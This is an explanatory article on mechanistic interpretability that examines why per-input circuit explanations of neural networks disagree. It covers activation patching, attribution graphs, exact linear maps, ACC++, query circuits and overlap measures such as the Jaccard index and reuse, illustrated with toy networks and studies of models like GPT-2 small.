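# When Per-Input Explanations of a Neural Network Disagree

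## What a per-input explanation claims, and when two of them contradict each other

A per-input explanation of a neural network is an account of which parts of the network produced its output on one input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, produce such explanations for one sentence or question at a time. The explanations often differ between inputs, even when the inputs seem to pose the same task. Many apparent conflicts arise only when someone applies an explanation to inputs other than the one it came from, so it helps to be exact about what a single explanation implies before asking why explanations differ.

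### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the later steps in a way that much subsequent work has adopted. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which passes through all the layers. Attention heads move information from one token's stream into another's. An MLP block (short for "multilayer perceptron") is a small conventional network that works on each position separately. Both heads and MLP blocks compute an output from the stream's current contents and add it back to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and all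 earlier outputs. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, with higher scores for likelier tokens.

Because contributions add up, a head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 without the layers in between processing its output. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a small part of this graph that they think is responsible for some behaviour.

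### Mary, John and the drink

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Mary appears only once in the prompt, while John, the subject, appears twice. They generated the prompts from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with blanks for random names, places and items. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

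A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads, whose main groups follow that procedure fairly closely. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then steer later heads away from both occurrences of "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. A lot of later work on circuits uses the same task, partly because researchers can compare their results with this circuit.

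### How researchers decide that a component matters

The bluntest test is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing what changes. The contribution can be set to zero, but that value is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the average level of what they normally receive. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and instead replaced each head's activity with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name is repeated.

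Patching is more selective, because its results are always relative to the difference between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates patching with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activity replaced by the saved Louvre version. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Patching a component that only registers that the text is in English will have no effect, since both prompts are in English.

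The result also depends on the direction of the swap. The prompt that produces the behaviour is called clean, and the altered prompt corrupted. Inserting corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while inserting clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example how much the two tests can differ. If a behaviour requires both components A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, so the first test finds both, but restoring only one has no effect, so the second test finds neither. If either A or B is enough by itself, the results reverse. Two experimenters using the same pair of prompts can therefore get different lists of components without either having made a mistake.

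Patching takes a lot of compute because it needs a separate run for every component. Attribution scores estimate the same effects with less compute. They are usually calculated by multiplying the change in a component's activity between the two prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that activity. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use attribution scores to build their per-input circuits. They score every component on one prompt and keep the top few per cent.

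### One input or a whole task

A task-level explanation is meant to hold for all inputs of a kind. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the standard way to get one. The researcher computes an attribution score for each connection on each example, averages the scores over the dataset, and keeps the top-ranked connections until the circuit is faithful enough, often at least 80%. Faithfulness here is a ratio:

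(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, C is the circuit running with everything else ablated, G is the full network, and ∅ is the network with the circuit's components ablated as well. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole. Li and Subramani take another route to a task-level circuit and keep the components that recur in at least a chosen share of the per-input circuits.

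Rai and colleagues object that averaging over examples assumes, without testing, that the model performs the same computation on all of them. The procedure returns one circuit whatever the data. Per-input explanations avoid that assumption, but they cover less. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results don't describe behaviour outside the prompts used. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, are similarly explicit about the limits of their own method, which rewrites a model's computation on one prompt in more readable units. They compare the rewritten model to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with a simpler one that matches it closely near a chosen point and less well further away.

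### A network small enough to check by hand

How an explanation can be exact and still fail elsewhere is easiest to see in a network with two inputs, both positive numbers, and one hidden unit:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network returns the larger of its two inputs. *Metric-Entropy Limits on the Approximation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2024) uses this familiar construction, with the inputs swapped, as a step towards networks that find the maximum of a longer list.

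At the input (3, 1), the hidden unit receives 3 − 1 = 2 and passes it on, so the output is 2 + 1 = 3. Raising x1 a little raises the output by the same amount. Raising x2 a little lowers the hidden unit and raises the direct term by equal amounts, so the output doesn't change. The gradient is therefore 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, and the local account is "only x1 matters", or y = x1.

At (1, 3) the hidden unit receives −2 and outputs 0, so the output is 0 + 3 = 3. A small change in x1 has no effect here, while a small change in x2 changes the output by the same amount. The local account is "only x2 matters", or y = x2. The output is 3 again, but for what looks like the opposite reason.

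Neither account is an approximation. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, proved that any classifier built from units of this type is equivalent to a collection of linear classifiers, each exactly right within its own region of the input space. The toy network has two regions, one on each side of the line x1 = x2, and each account is exact throughout its region. Outside it, the account fails:

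| Input (x1, x2) | Prediction of "y = x1" | Prediction of "y = x2" | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| (3, 5) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| (5, 3) | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Averaging the two accounts gives a formula that is wrong at both of the points they came from. The mean gradient is ½ for both x1 and x2, which suggests y = (x1 + x2)/2. That formula predicts 2 at (3, 1) and (1, 3), where the network outputs 3. The summary "both inputs matter" is true, but it leaves out when each one does. The correct general account is that y = x1 if x1 is larger, and otherwise y = x2. No gradient at a single point contains that condition. The method of Chu and colleagues supplies it by returning the inequalities that bound each region along with the linear rule inside. But a network with N hidden ReLU units can have up to 2ᴺ on-off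 patterns, and attention in a transformer is not piecewise linear, so nobody can write out the regions in full for a language model.

### Real difference, equivalent accounts, contradiction

When two explanations differ, the useful test is to compare what each predicts would happen if part of the network or its input changed. This test has precedents in philosophy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats explaining an outcome as identifying what makes a difference to it and answering "what-if-things-were-different" questions about it. By this test, a disagreement between explanations can mean three different things.

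The network may compute differently on the two inputs. In the toy case, deleting the hidden unit drops the output from 3 to 1 at (3, 1) but changes nothing at (1, 3), so the explanations differ. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a cleaner case in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from earlier in the text or ignore the text and answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of the trained models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Accurate explanations of those models therefore have to differ between the cues.

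The evidence from ordinary language models is less clear-cut. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports subtle differences in GPT-2 small between sentences that name Mary first and sentences that name John first. Franco, Rohr and colleagues found in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) that circuits for single prompts of the indirect object task fall into clusters that depend on the prompt's format.

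The toy network can also be described as doing one computation, returning the larger number, instead of two. "Return the larger" and "copy x1 here, copy x2 there" predict the same output for every input, so the choice between them is partly a choice of how finely to describe the network. Pîslar and Magliacane (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, choose the finer description. They model a network as being in different computational states on different inputs, and find that this describes a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned on two toy tasks more accurately. They also find a trade-off between how many inputs the simple models cover and how faithful the description is. But under either description, the effect of deleting the hidden unit differs between the two inputs.

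Other explanations look different but describe the same computation. At (3, 1) one can report that x2 has no influence, or that x2 lowers the hidden unit by 1 and adds 1 back by the direct route. Both reports agree about what a small change in x2 does to the output. Scoring rules can also give different numbers without contradicting each other. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) discusses a network that returns the smaller of two inputs. Gradient-based methods give all the credit to the smaller input, which the paper says "can obscure the fact that both inputs are relevant". Its alternative rule averages each input's effect with and without the other input, which splits the credit evenly in that network. Applied to the larger-of-two network at (3, 1), the rule assigns 2.5 to x1 and 0.5 to x2, where gradient times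 input gives 3 and 0. Both sets of scores are correct, because the first describes switching the inputs on from zero and the second describes small changes around (3, 1).

Circuits extracted from different inputs can also be equivalent. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for a copying task from prompts with common tokens and from prompts with rare ones. The circuits had different connections, but each worked roughly as well on the other's prompts.

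Two explanations contradict each other, rather than merely differ, when they predict different results for the same input or the same intervention, so that at least one must be false. If one researcher holds that deleting the hidden unit at (3, 1) leaves the output at 3, and another that it lowers the output to 1, running the network shows that the second is right. The literature sometimes uses a looser standard. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations can be incompatible in this sense and still pass every test the researchers set. Méloux and colleagues also note that explanations often coexist without conflict because they answer different questions or simplify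 at different levels.

By the stricter standard, "only x1 matters at (3, 1)" and "only x2 matters at (1, 3)" cannot contradict each other, because they make predictions about different inputs. They conflict when someone drops the inputs and reads them as general claims. At (1, 3), "only x1 matters" then predicts an output of 1, while "only x2 matters" predicts 3. Most contradictions between per-input explanations come from reading a local explanation as a general one, and the remedy is to restore the missing condition before looking for an error in either explanation.

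An explanation can overreach even on a single input. At (3, 1), the explanation y = x1 predicts that setting x1 to zero will bring the output to 0. The network instead returns 1, because the change crosses the line x1 = x2 and the output becomes x2. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads that normally do not copy the name began copying it. An explanation of the intact network's behaviour on one sentence may be right about that sentence and still mispredict the result of an ablation on it.

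Anyone who infers a model's goals from a set of explained cases can make the same mistake of treating local explanations as general ones. Suppose an auditor explains the toy network at (3, 1), (4, 2) and (9, 5). The three explanations are exact and agree with each other, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude from them that the network always returns its first input. A claim about goals covers situations unlike the ones already explained, so how well supported it is depends on how the cases were chosen as well as on whether their explanations agree.

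## How an explanation is fitted to a single input

The explanation y = x1 of the larger-of-two network depends on the hidden unit being on, as it is for the input (3, 1). Assuming the unit is on turns the network into a linear formula, which fails when the unit is off. Methods for explaining language models work in a similar way. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, records some of its internal values, and treats them as constants while explaining the rest. The constants are right for that prompt, but the model would usually compute different values on another prompt.

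### A whole model as one linear map

The most literal version of this idea turns the entire model into a matrix. *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a transformer with ReLU units is linear on a single input if two intermediate quantities are treated as constants. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) extended the approach to recent open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

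Three kinds of step stand in the way of linearity. The MLP blocks of these models use smooth gates in place of ReLU's on-off switch, so that a number x becomes x times a gate value that itself depends on x. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from other tokens, with weights that depend on the vectors. Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its own size. Each step has the form A(x)·x, a multiplier that depends on the input times the input itself. Golden runs the model, records every multiplier, and holds it at the recorded value. Only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition remain, and a chain of such steps collapses into

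y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

where xᵢ is the vector for the i-th token, Jᵢ is a matrix, and y is the final vector from which the model computes its next-token scores. Placed side by side, the matrices form a single large one. In Llama 3.2 3B each has 3,072 rows and columns, and each depends on the whole prompt even though it multiplies only one token's vector.

The formula reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. In an earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), the error was around 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. The error shrinks as precision increases, which suggests that it comes from rounding and that the formula is otherwise exact.

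But the match is guaranteed only at that input. For example, the function Swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x) has a gate, sigmoid(x), which is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. At x = 2 the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the gate gives the formula 0.881x, which is correct at x = 2. At x = −2 the formula gives −1.762, while the real output is −0.238. It is also slightly wrong near x = 2. Raising x from 2 to 2.1 raises the real output by 0.109, but raises the formula's output by 0.088. In the ReLU network of the previous section, the gate stayed constant throughout a region, so the local formula was also right about small changes. Here the gate changes whenever x does. Golden therefore calls the map pointwise linear rather than piecewise linear, and notes that the matrices for nearby inputs can be extremely different. The matrices must be recomputed for every prompt, which takes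 about ten seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B.

How much an explanation misses by treating some quantities as constants seems to depend on the task. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the output responds to the input through the frozen quantities (attention scores and normalisation) and through everything else. On two sentiment-classification datasets, the average gradient through the frozen quantities was below 0.001, compared with 10.35 and 1.55 through the rest. For English-to-German translation, it was 2.26 through the frozen quantities and 15.05 through the rest. Ignoring attention scores therefore missed almost nothing when their model classified sentiment, but considerably more when it translated.

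To read a matrix of this size, Golden breaks it into its strongest input and output directions and finds the words nearest to each. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the input directions include "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions include "most" and "first". Golden also gave Qwen 3 8B the prompt "Here is a painting of the" and blended in a matrix from the prompt "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer. The model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Golden takes this pilot result as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. The result also illustrates how much of the original prompt survives in the frozen values.

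### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs to try to identify the steps between tokens and output, which a matrix from tokens to output doesn't show. Most of the nodes are features, meaning directions in the model's activity that ideally stand for one concept each. Each edge is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another on a particular prompt.

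The features come from an auxiliary network, the cross-layer transcoder, which the researchers train once on a broad range of text to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated output of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises activity, so few features are active at once. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 of the 30 million features are active at each token. When the researchers replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer research model with a transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts.

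They therefore correct the model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an "error node" equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version of it. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the denominators in the normalisation layers at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss, the outputs would match however poor the features were, so the match is not evidence that the features describe what the model did.

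With these quantities fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. In simplified form,

edge from s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

If a source feature has activity 4 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the target's input. Adding up the contributions from all the edges into a target gives its total input, which determines whether and how strongly the target is active. The source feature's activity changes from prompt to prompt, and so does the part of the weight that comes from paths through attention heads, because it scales with the frozen attention. The part that comes from the direct path along the residual stream is the same for all inputs.

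The raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The researchers rank nodes by their total influence on the output along all paths and prune the weak ones. Their default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. The threshold is arbitrary and affects what a reader sees. They then group related features by hand.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the corresponding initials, and these feed features that promote "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the model attends, which the graph does not cover.

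Since the graph describes a substitute for the model, the researchers check it by changing features in the model itself. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlates fairly well (0.72) with how much ablating the first changes the activity of the second. When they make the same change in the substitute and in the real model, the effects one layer later point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grow over subsequent layers. These experiments hold attention at its original values, as the graphs do, so they cannot reveal errors that come from freezing attention.

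On some prompts, most of the nodes are error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. An auditor would probably be interested in unusual prompts like this one, but the transcoder is likely to do worst on text unlike its training data.

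### What frozen attention leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. This edge correctly shows that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. But the graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why the relevant heads attended to that word and not to "visiting" or "sad". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B beside 1945 but doesn't explain how the model picked that option.

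Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled in much of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head scores each pair of tokens by taking the product of two vectors, one from the token doing the attending and one from the token it might attend to, and then turns the scores into attention weights. If each vector is a sum of features, the score expands into one term for every pair of features, plus some terms for biases and errors. The largest terms show which combinations of features made the head attend where it did. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, so that a reader knows which heads to look at.

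For the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers found two steps. At the first "Sally", certain heads attend to a title that precedes a name and copy the information that the last word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, and copy "Sally" forward. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the calculation of attention scores for the heads involved. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate for the disabled ones.

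On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended more to positions where "correct answer" features were active, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

The extension has its own drawbacks. To separate the contributions of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite the residual stream at each layer as a sum of a few features. The effects that pass through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, and they warn that these effects may be highly specific to the prompt. The method also explains a token's attention score more fully than the attention the token receives. A head divides its attention among tokens, so one token can receive more because the others scored low, and finding the features that lowered the other scores still requires manual inspection.

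### Tracing attention backwards with ACC++

ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication) addresses the question left out of the original attribution graphs. It comes from *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) and is the method behind the clusters of indirect-object circuits mentioned earlier. It needs one run of the model and no auxiliary network.

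The trace begins at the output, with the components that directly raise the score of the right answer. Suppose one of them is an attention head at the last token that attends strongly to "Mary". ACC++ then searches for the earlier signals that caused that attention. The head's trained weights define a set of directions in the residual stream that the head is sensitive to, and these directions are the same for every prompt. Each candidate signal is what one earlier component wrote along one of these directions. Its importance score is its average effect on the attention weight as all the head's attention scores grow from zero to their actual values. The attention weight depends on how the tokens' scores compare, so a signal that raises every token's score by the same amount has no effect and gets an importance score of zero.

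The procedure then removes candidates, starting with the most important, and recalculates the head's attention to the token after each removal. It stops when that attention falls below 2.5/d, where d is the number of tokens available to the head. This is 2.5 times what the token would get if the head spread its attention evenly.

In a made-up example with ten tokens, the rule sets the threshold at 25%. "Mary" has a score of 4 and the other nine tokens have 0, so "Mary" gets 86% of the attention. Three signals contribute 2.5, 1 and 0.5 to that score. Removing the largest lowers the attention on "Mary" to 33%, which is still above the threshold. Removing the second as well lowers it to 15%, and the search ends. The explanation consists of the two removed signals. It omits the third, even though that signal also pushed attention towards "Mary".

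ACC++ runs this search separately for signals at the attending token and at the tokens it can attend to, holding one side fixed while it varies the other. It then adds the components that wrote the selected signals to the circuit. For those that are attention heads, it repeats the search, moving back towards the first layer.

Attention for the head under study can therefore change, but everything the earlier components wrote during the original run stays fixed. Signals are removed only in the calculation, so the search does not detect whether the rest of the model would compensate for their absence, as Wang and colleagues saw in GPT-2 small. The importance scores also stay fixed. Franco and colleagues tried recalculating them after each removal and got worse circuits. They chose the number 2.5 because the distribution of attention weights bends at about that point in the three models they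 studied, and they leave open whether it suits other settings. They also found evidence that the signals affect the model's behavior. Intervening on them in the indirect object task changed performance substantially, while intervening on random signals had much weaker effects.

### Query circuits

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) look for a circuit, a subset of the model's connections, that is enough to reproduce its answer to one query. They compare the query with a corrupted version that lacks the key information. For a multiple-choice question, they replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keep the options. They give each connection an attribution score based on the difference between the two versions and keep the highest-scoring ones. They then run the circuit with all other connections carrying their activity from the corrupted query.

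The values held fixed come from a different prompt, and the choice of that prompt determines which part of the model's computation the circuit describes. If that prompt keeps the same options, the circuit covers how the model relates the question to the options. Wu and Barez point out that if one instead corrupts the query by changing the labels from letters to numbers, the circuit will mostly contain connections that match labels.

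The usual faithfulness ratio, described in the previous section, behaves badly on single questions. In one marketing question from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exams, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave the right option a probability 0.04 lower than the average wrong one. The figure was −0.16 on the corrupted query and +0.10 for a circuit of 5,000 connections. The usual ratio comes out at 2.15, as though the circuit had recovered more than twice the model's performance. But a circuit that answers better than the model does not explain the model's answer. Wu and Barez propose a measure that penalises misses in either direction, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

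NDF = 1 − min( |L(model) − L(circuit)| / |L(model) − L(corrupted)| , 1 )

L is the gap between right and wrong answers. In the example, the circuit's result differs from the model's by 0.14, while the corruption changes the model's result by only 0.12, so the NDF is 0. A circuit that matches the model exactly scores 1. The measure can be harsh when the corruption has little effect, as here, because even a small error then brings the score down to 0. Because it compares only L, it can't distinguish between circuits that reach the same gap in different ways.

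Scores computed from one query were too noisy to pick good circuits. Wu and Barez had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question, built a circuit from each version's scores, tested all ten on the original question, and kept the best. On MMLU, circuits chosen this way reached an average NDF of 0.6 with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total. Circuits built from the original question's scores alone required about 200,000 connections (51.7%) to do as well. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 5,000 connections (0.3%) gave an NDF of 0.4 on astronomy questions.

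Choosing the best of ten circuits by the same measure used to report the result inflates that result somewhat, but luck doesn't explain all of it. On the astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 connections. Wu and Barez also compared seven circuits of 500 connections each for one indirect-object prompt: one from the prompt, five from paraphrases and one averaged over 1,000 prompts. All seven shared 66 connections. They also tested 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias. Removing gender-related features found with the most faithful of ten circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 on the logit scale, compared with 0.23 for the least faithful, so the measure appears to track something about how the model works. Still, an NDF of 0.6 leaves a large part of the answer unexplained, and the best circuit for a question may be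 based on scores from a different wording of it.

The four methods fix different things, so two of them can disagree about a prompt simply because one varies what the other holds constant:

| Method | Unit of explanation | What is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Exact linear map | One matrix per input token | MLP gates, attention weights and normalisation denominators, at their values on the prompt |
| Attribution graph | Transcoder features and the edges between them | Attention patterns, normalisation denominators and error nodes, at their values on the prompt |
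| ACC++ | Signals, each written by one component along one direction that a head reads | Outputs of earlier components, at their values on the prompt; importance scores, after one calculation |
| Query circuit | Connections between attention heads and MLP blocks | Activity on all connections outside the circuit, at its values on the corrupted query |

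## Measuring how far two explanations agree

When researchers explain many prompts with the same method, the resulting circuits rarely match exactly. They usually compare the circuits by counting shared components. This count is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because it depends heavily on which units they count and how many of those units the circuits contain. It also measures how much the circuits differ, not whether they contradict each other. A few measures, mostly from work on classifiers, identify explanations that cannot both be right.

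### Counting shared components

Suppose a method returns these circuits for three prompts, with a number standing for each component:

A = {1, 2, 3, 4}, B = {1, 2, 3, 5}, C = {1, 6, 7, 8}

The Jaccard index of two sets is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B share three components out of five, so their index is 0.60. A and C share one out of seven, as do B and C, so the index for each of these pairs is 0.14.

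The Jaccard index compares two circuits at a time. Li and Subramani instead compare each circuit with a consensus circuit, S_P, which contains every component that appears in at least a share P of the per-input circuits. Reuse@P is the average fraction of a per-input circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit:

Reuse@P = average over prompts i of |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

With P at 50%, a component must appear in at least two of the three example circuits, so the consensus circuit is {1, 2, 3}. It covers three quarters of A, three quarters of B and one quarter of C, and Reuse@50% is 0.58. With P at 100%, only component 1 qualifies, and reuse drops to 0.25.

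An average like this can hide a split between groups of prompts. If half the prompts give the circuit {1, 2, 3, 4} and the other half give {5, 6, 7, 8}, each component appears in exactly half the circuits. At a 50% threshold, the consensus circuit contains all eight components and reuse is 100%, even though circuits from different halves share no components. At a 51% threshold, the consensus circuit is empty and reuse is zero. A researcher who suspects that prompts fall into clusters, as Franco and colleagues found for the indirect object task, should also look at the pairwise indices.

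The Jaccard index gives a component that decides the answer the same weight as one that barely qualified for inclusion. It also penalises differences in size. If one circuit contains all of another and is twice as large, their index is 0.5, although the larger circuit may only be a more complete version of the smaller.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Circuits drawn at random overlap too. If a network has N components and each circuit contains k of them, two random circuits share k²/N components on average, and their Jaccard index is about

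k / (2N − k)

For two random circuits that each contain 10% of the network, the expected overlap is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) applies the formula to circuits made of connections, which far outnumber heads in a model. For circuits of 200 connections, the expected overlap is 0.0031. The study's circuits had an average overlap of 0.14, about 45 times as much, but the median pair shared only 4% of its connections. *Explanation Multiplicity* concludes that beating chance at this scale "is not evidence of much".

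*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) calculates the exact probability that two random sets would overlap as much as the observed ones. For sets of ten components, only about 5% of random pairs exceed an index of roughly 0.05, and the observed overlaps had a probability of at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. This rules out chance, but the test doesn't explain why the sets overlap or, as the paper notes, show whether one overlap is larger than another.

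The chance level can also be high. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) includes a comparison in which random sets of the same size had an overlap of 0.75–0.77. An index of 0.8 would be barely above chance in that comparison, though it would be remarkable for circuits that contain a tenth of a network. Chance-level overlap also does not prove that the selected parts are noise. In another of the paper's comparisons, the top ten attention heads overlapped hardly more than random ones (0.0059 against 0.0053), but in 16 of 18 cases, ablating the highest-ranked weights did more damage on average than ablating matched random weights.

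### Coarse circuits agree, fine ones do not

The most thorough study of agreement between per-input circuits is Li and Subramani's. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They studied five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. For each model and task, they extracted circuits from 1,000 examples and tested the effects of ablation on 200 others.

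Li and Subramani paired every example with a corrupted version that has a different answer, such as another sum. They then scored components with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). Simpler attribution scores use the gradient at a single point, and that gradient may be near zero even for a component that matters, so EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the original input. For each example, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of components.

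They did all this at two scales. The coarse circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and the fine ones of individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. At a 50% consensus threshold, the two scales give nearly opposite pictures:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median reuse within a task | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 |
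| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Reuse at either scale depends on the threshold. For heads and MLP blocks, mean reuse is 60.8% when a component must appear in 85% of the circuits, and 38.5% when it must appear in all of them. For neurons, reuse is below 2% even at a threshold of 75%. If the method had picked components at random, reuse would be zero even at 50%, because each component would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits and practically never in 500.

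Necessity measures how much the consensus circuit matters for the task. Li and Subramani ablated the circuit and, separately, a random set of components from the rest of the model with the same number of heads and blocks. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit rather than the random set, as a share of the model's original accuracy. It was clearly positive for five of the six tasks at the coarse scale. On Boolean expressions, coarse circuits had high reuse but little necessity, so components can recur on every prompt without the answer depending on them much more than on other components.

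The specificity gap measures how specific a circuit is to its task. It is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average it loses when the circuits of the other five tasks are ablated. For coarse circuits the gap was 0.7 percentage points, so a task lost about as much accuracy from ablating another task's circuit as from ablating its own. For neurons the gap was 29.4 points. Replacing activity with its mean instead of zero gave a similar contrast, with gaps of 1.6 points for coarse circuits and 36.1 for neurons. The contrast also held with a second attribution method.

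All the models have at most four billion parameters, and none of the tasks involves several steps or free-form text. Li and Subramani point out that larger models might have room for circuits that are both stable within a task and distinct between tasks.

### Why high agreement can be uninformative

A reuse of 88.6% may not be strong evidence that a model solves a task in one way, as Gemma 2 2B illustrates. The model has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, and a 10% circuit contains 24 of these components. On average, 20 to 24 of the 24 are MLP blocks, depending on the task, so the circuits contain most of the model's MLP blocks and few of its heads.

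Suppose a method ignored the prompt and picked 24 of the 26 MLP blocks at random. Any two of its circuits would share at least 22 blocks, for a Jaccard index of at least 0.85. Each block would appear in about 92% of the circuits, so the consensus circuit would contain all 26 and reuse would be 100%. Measured reuse for Gemma 2 2B is 91–100% on every task. Most of this agreement could come from the actual method's preference for MLP blocks, whatever the model is doing with them. The chance level of 0.05 is misleading because it assumes that every component is equally likely to be picked. A fairer baseline would draw random circuits with the same mix of heads and blocks.

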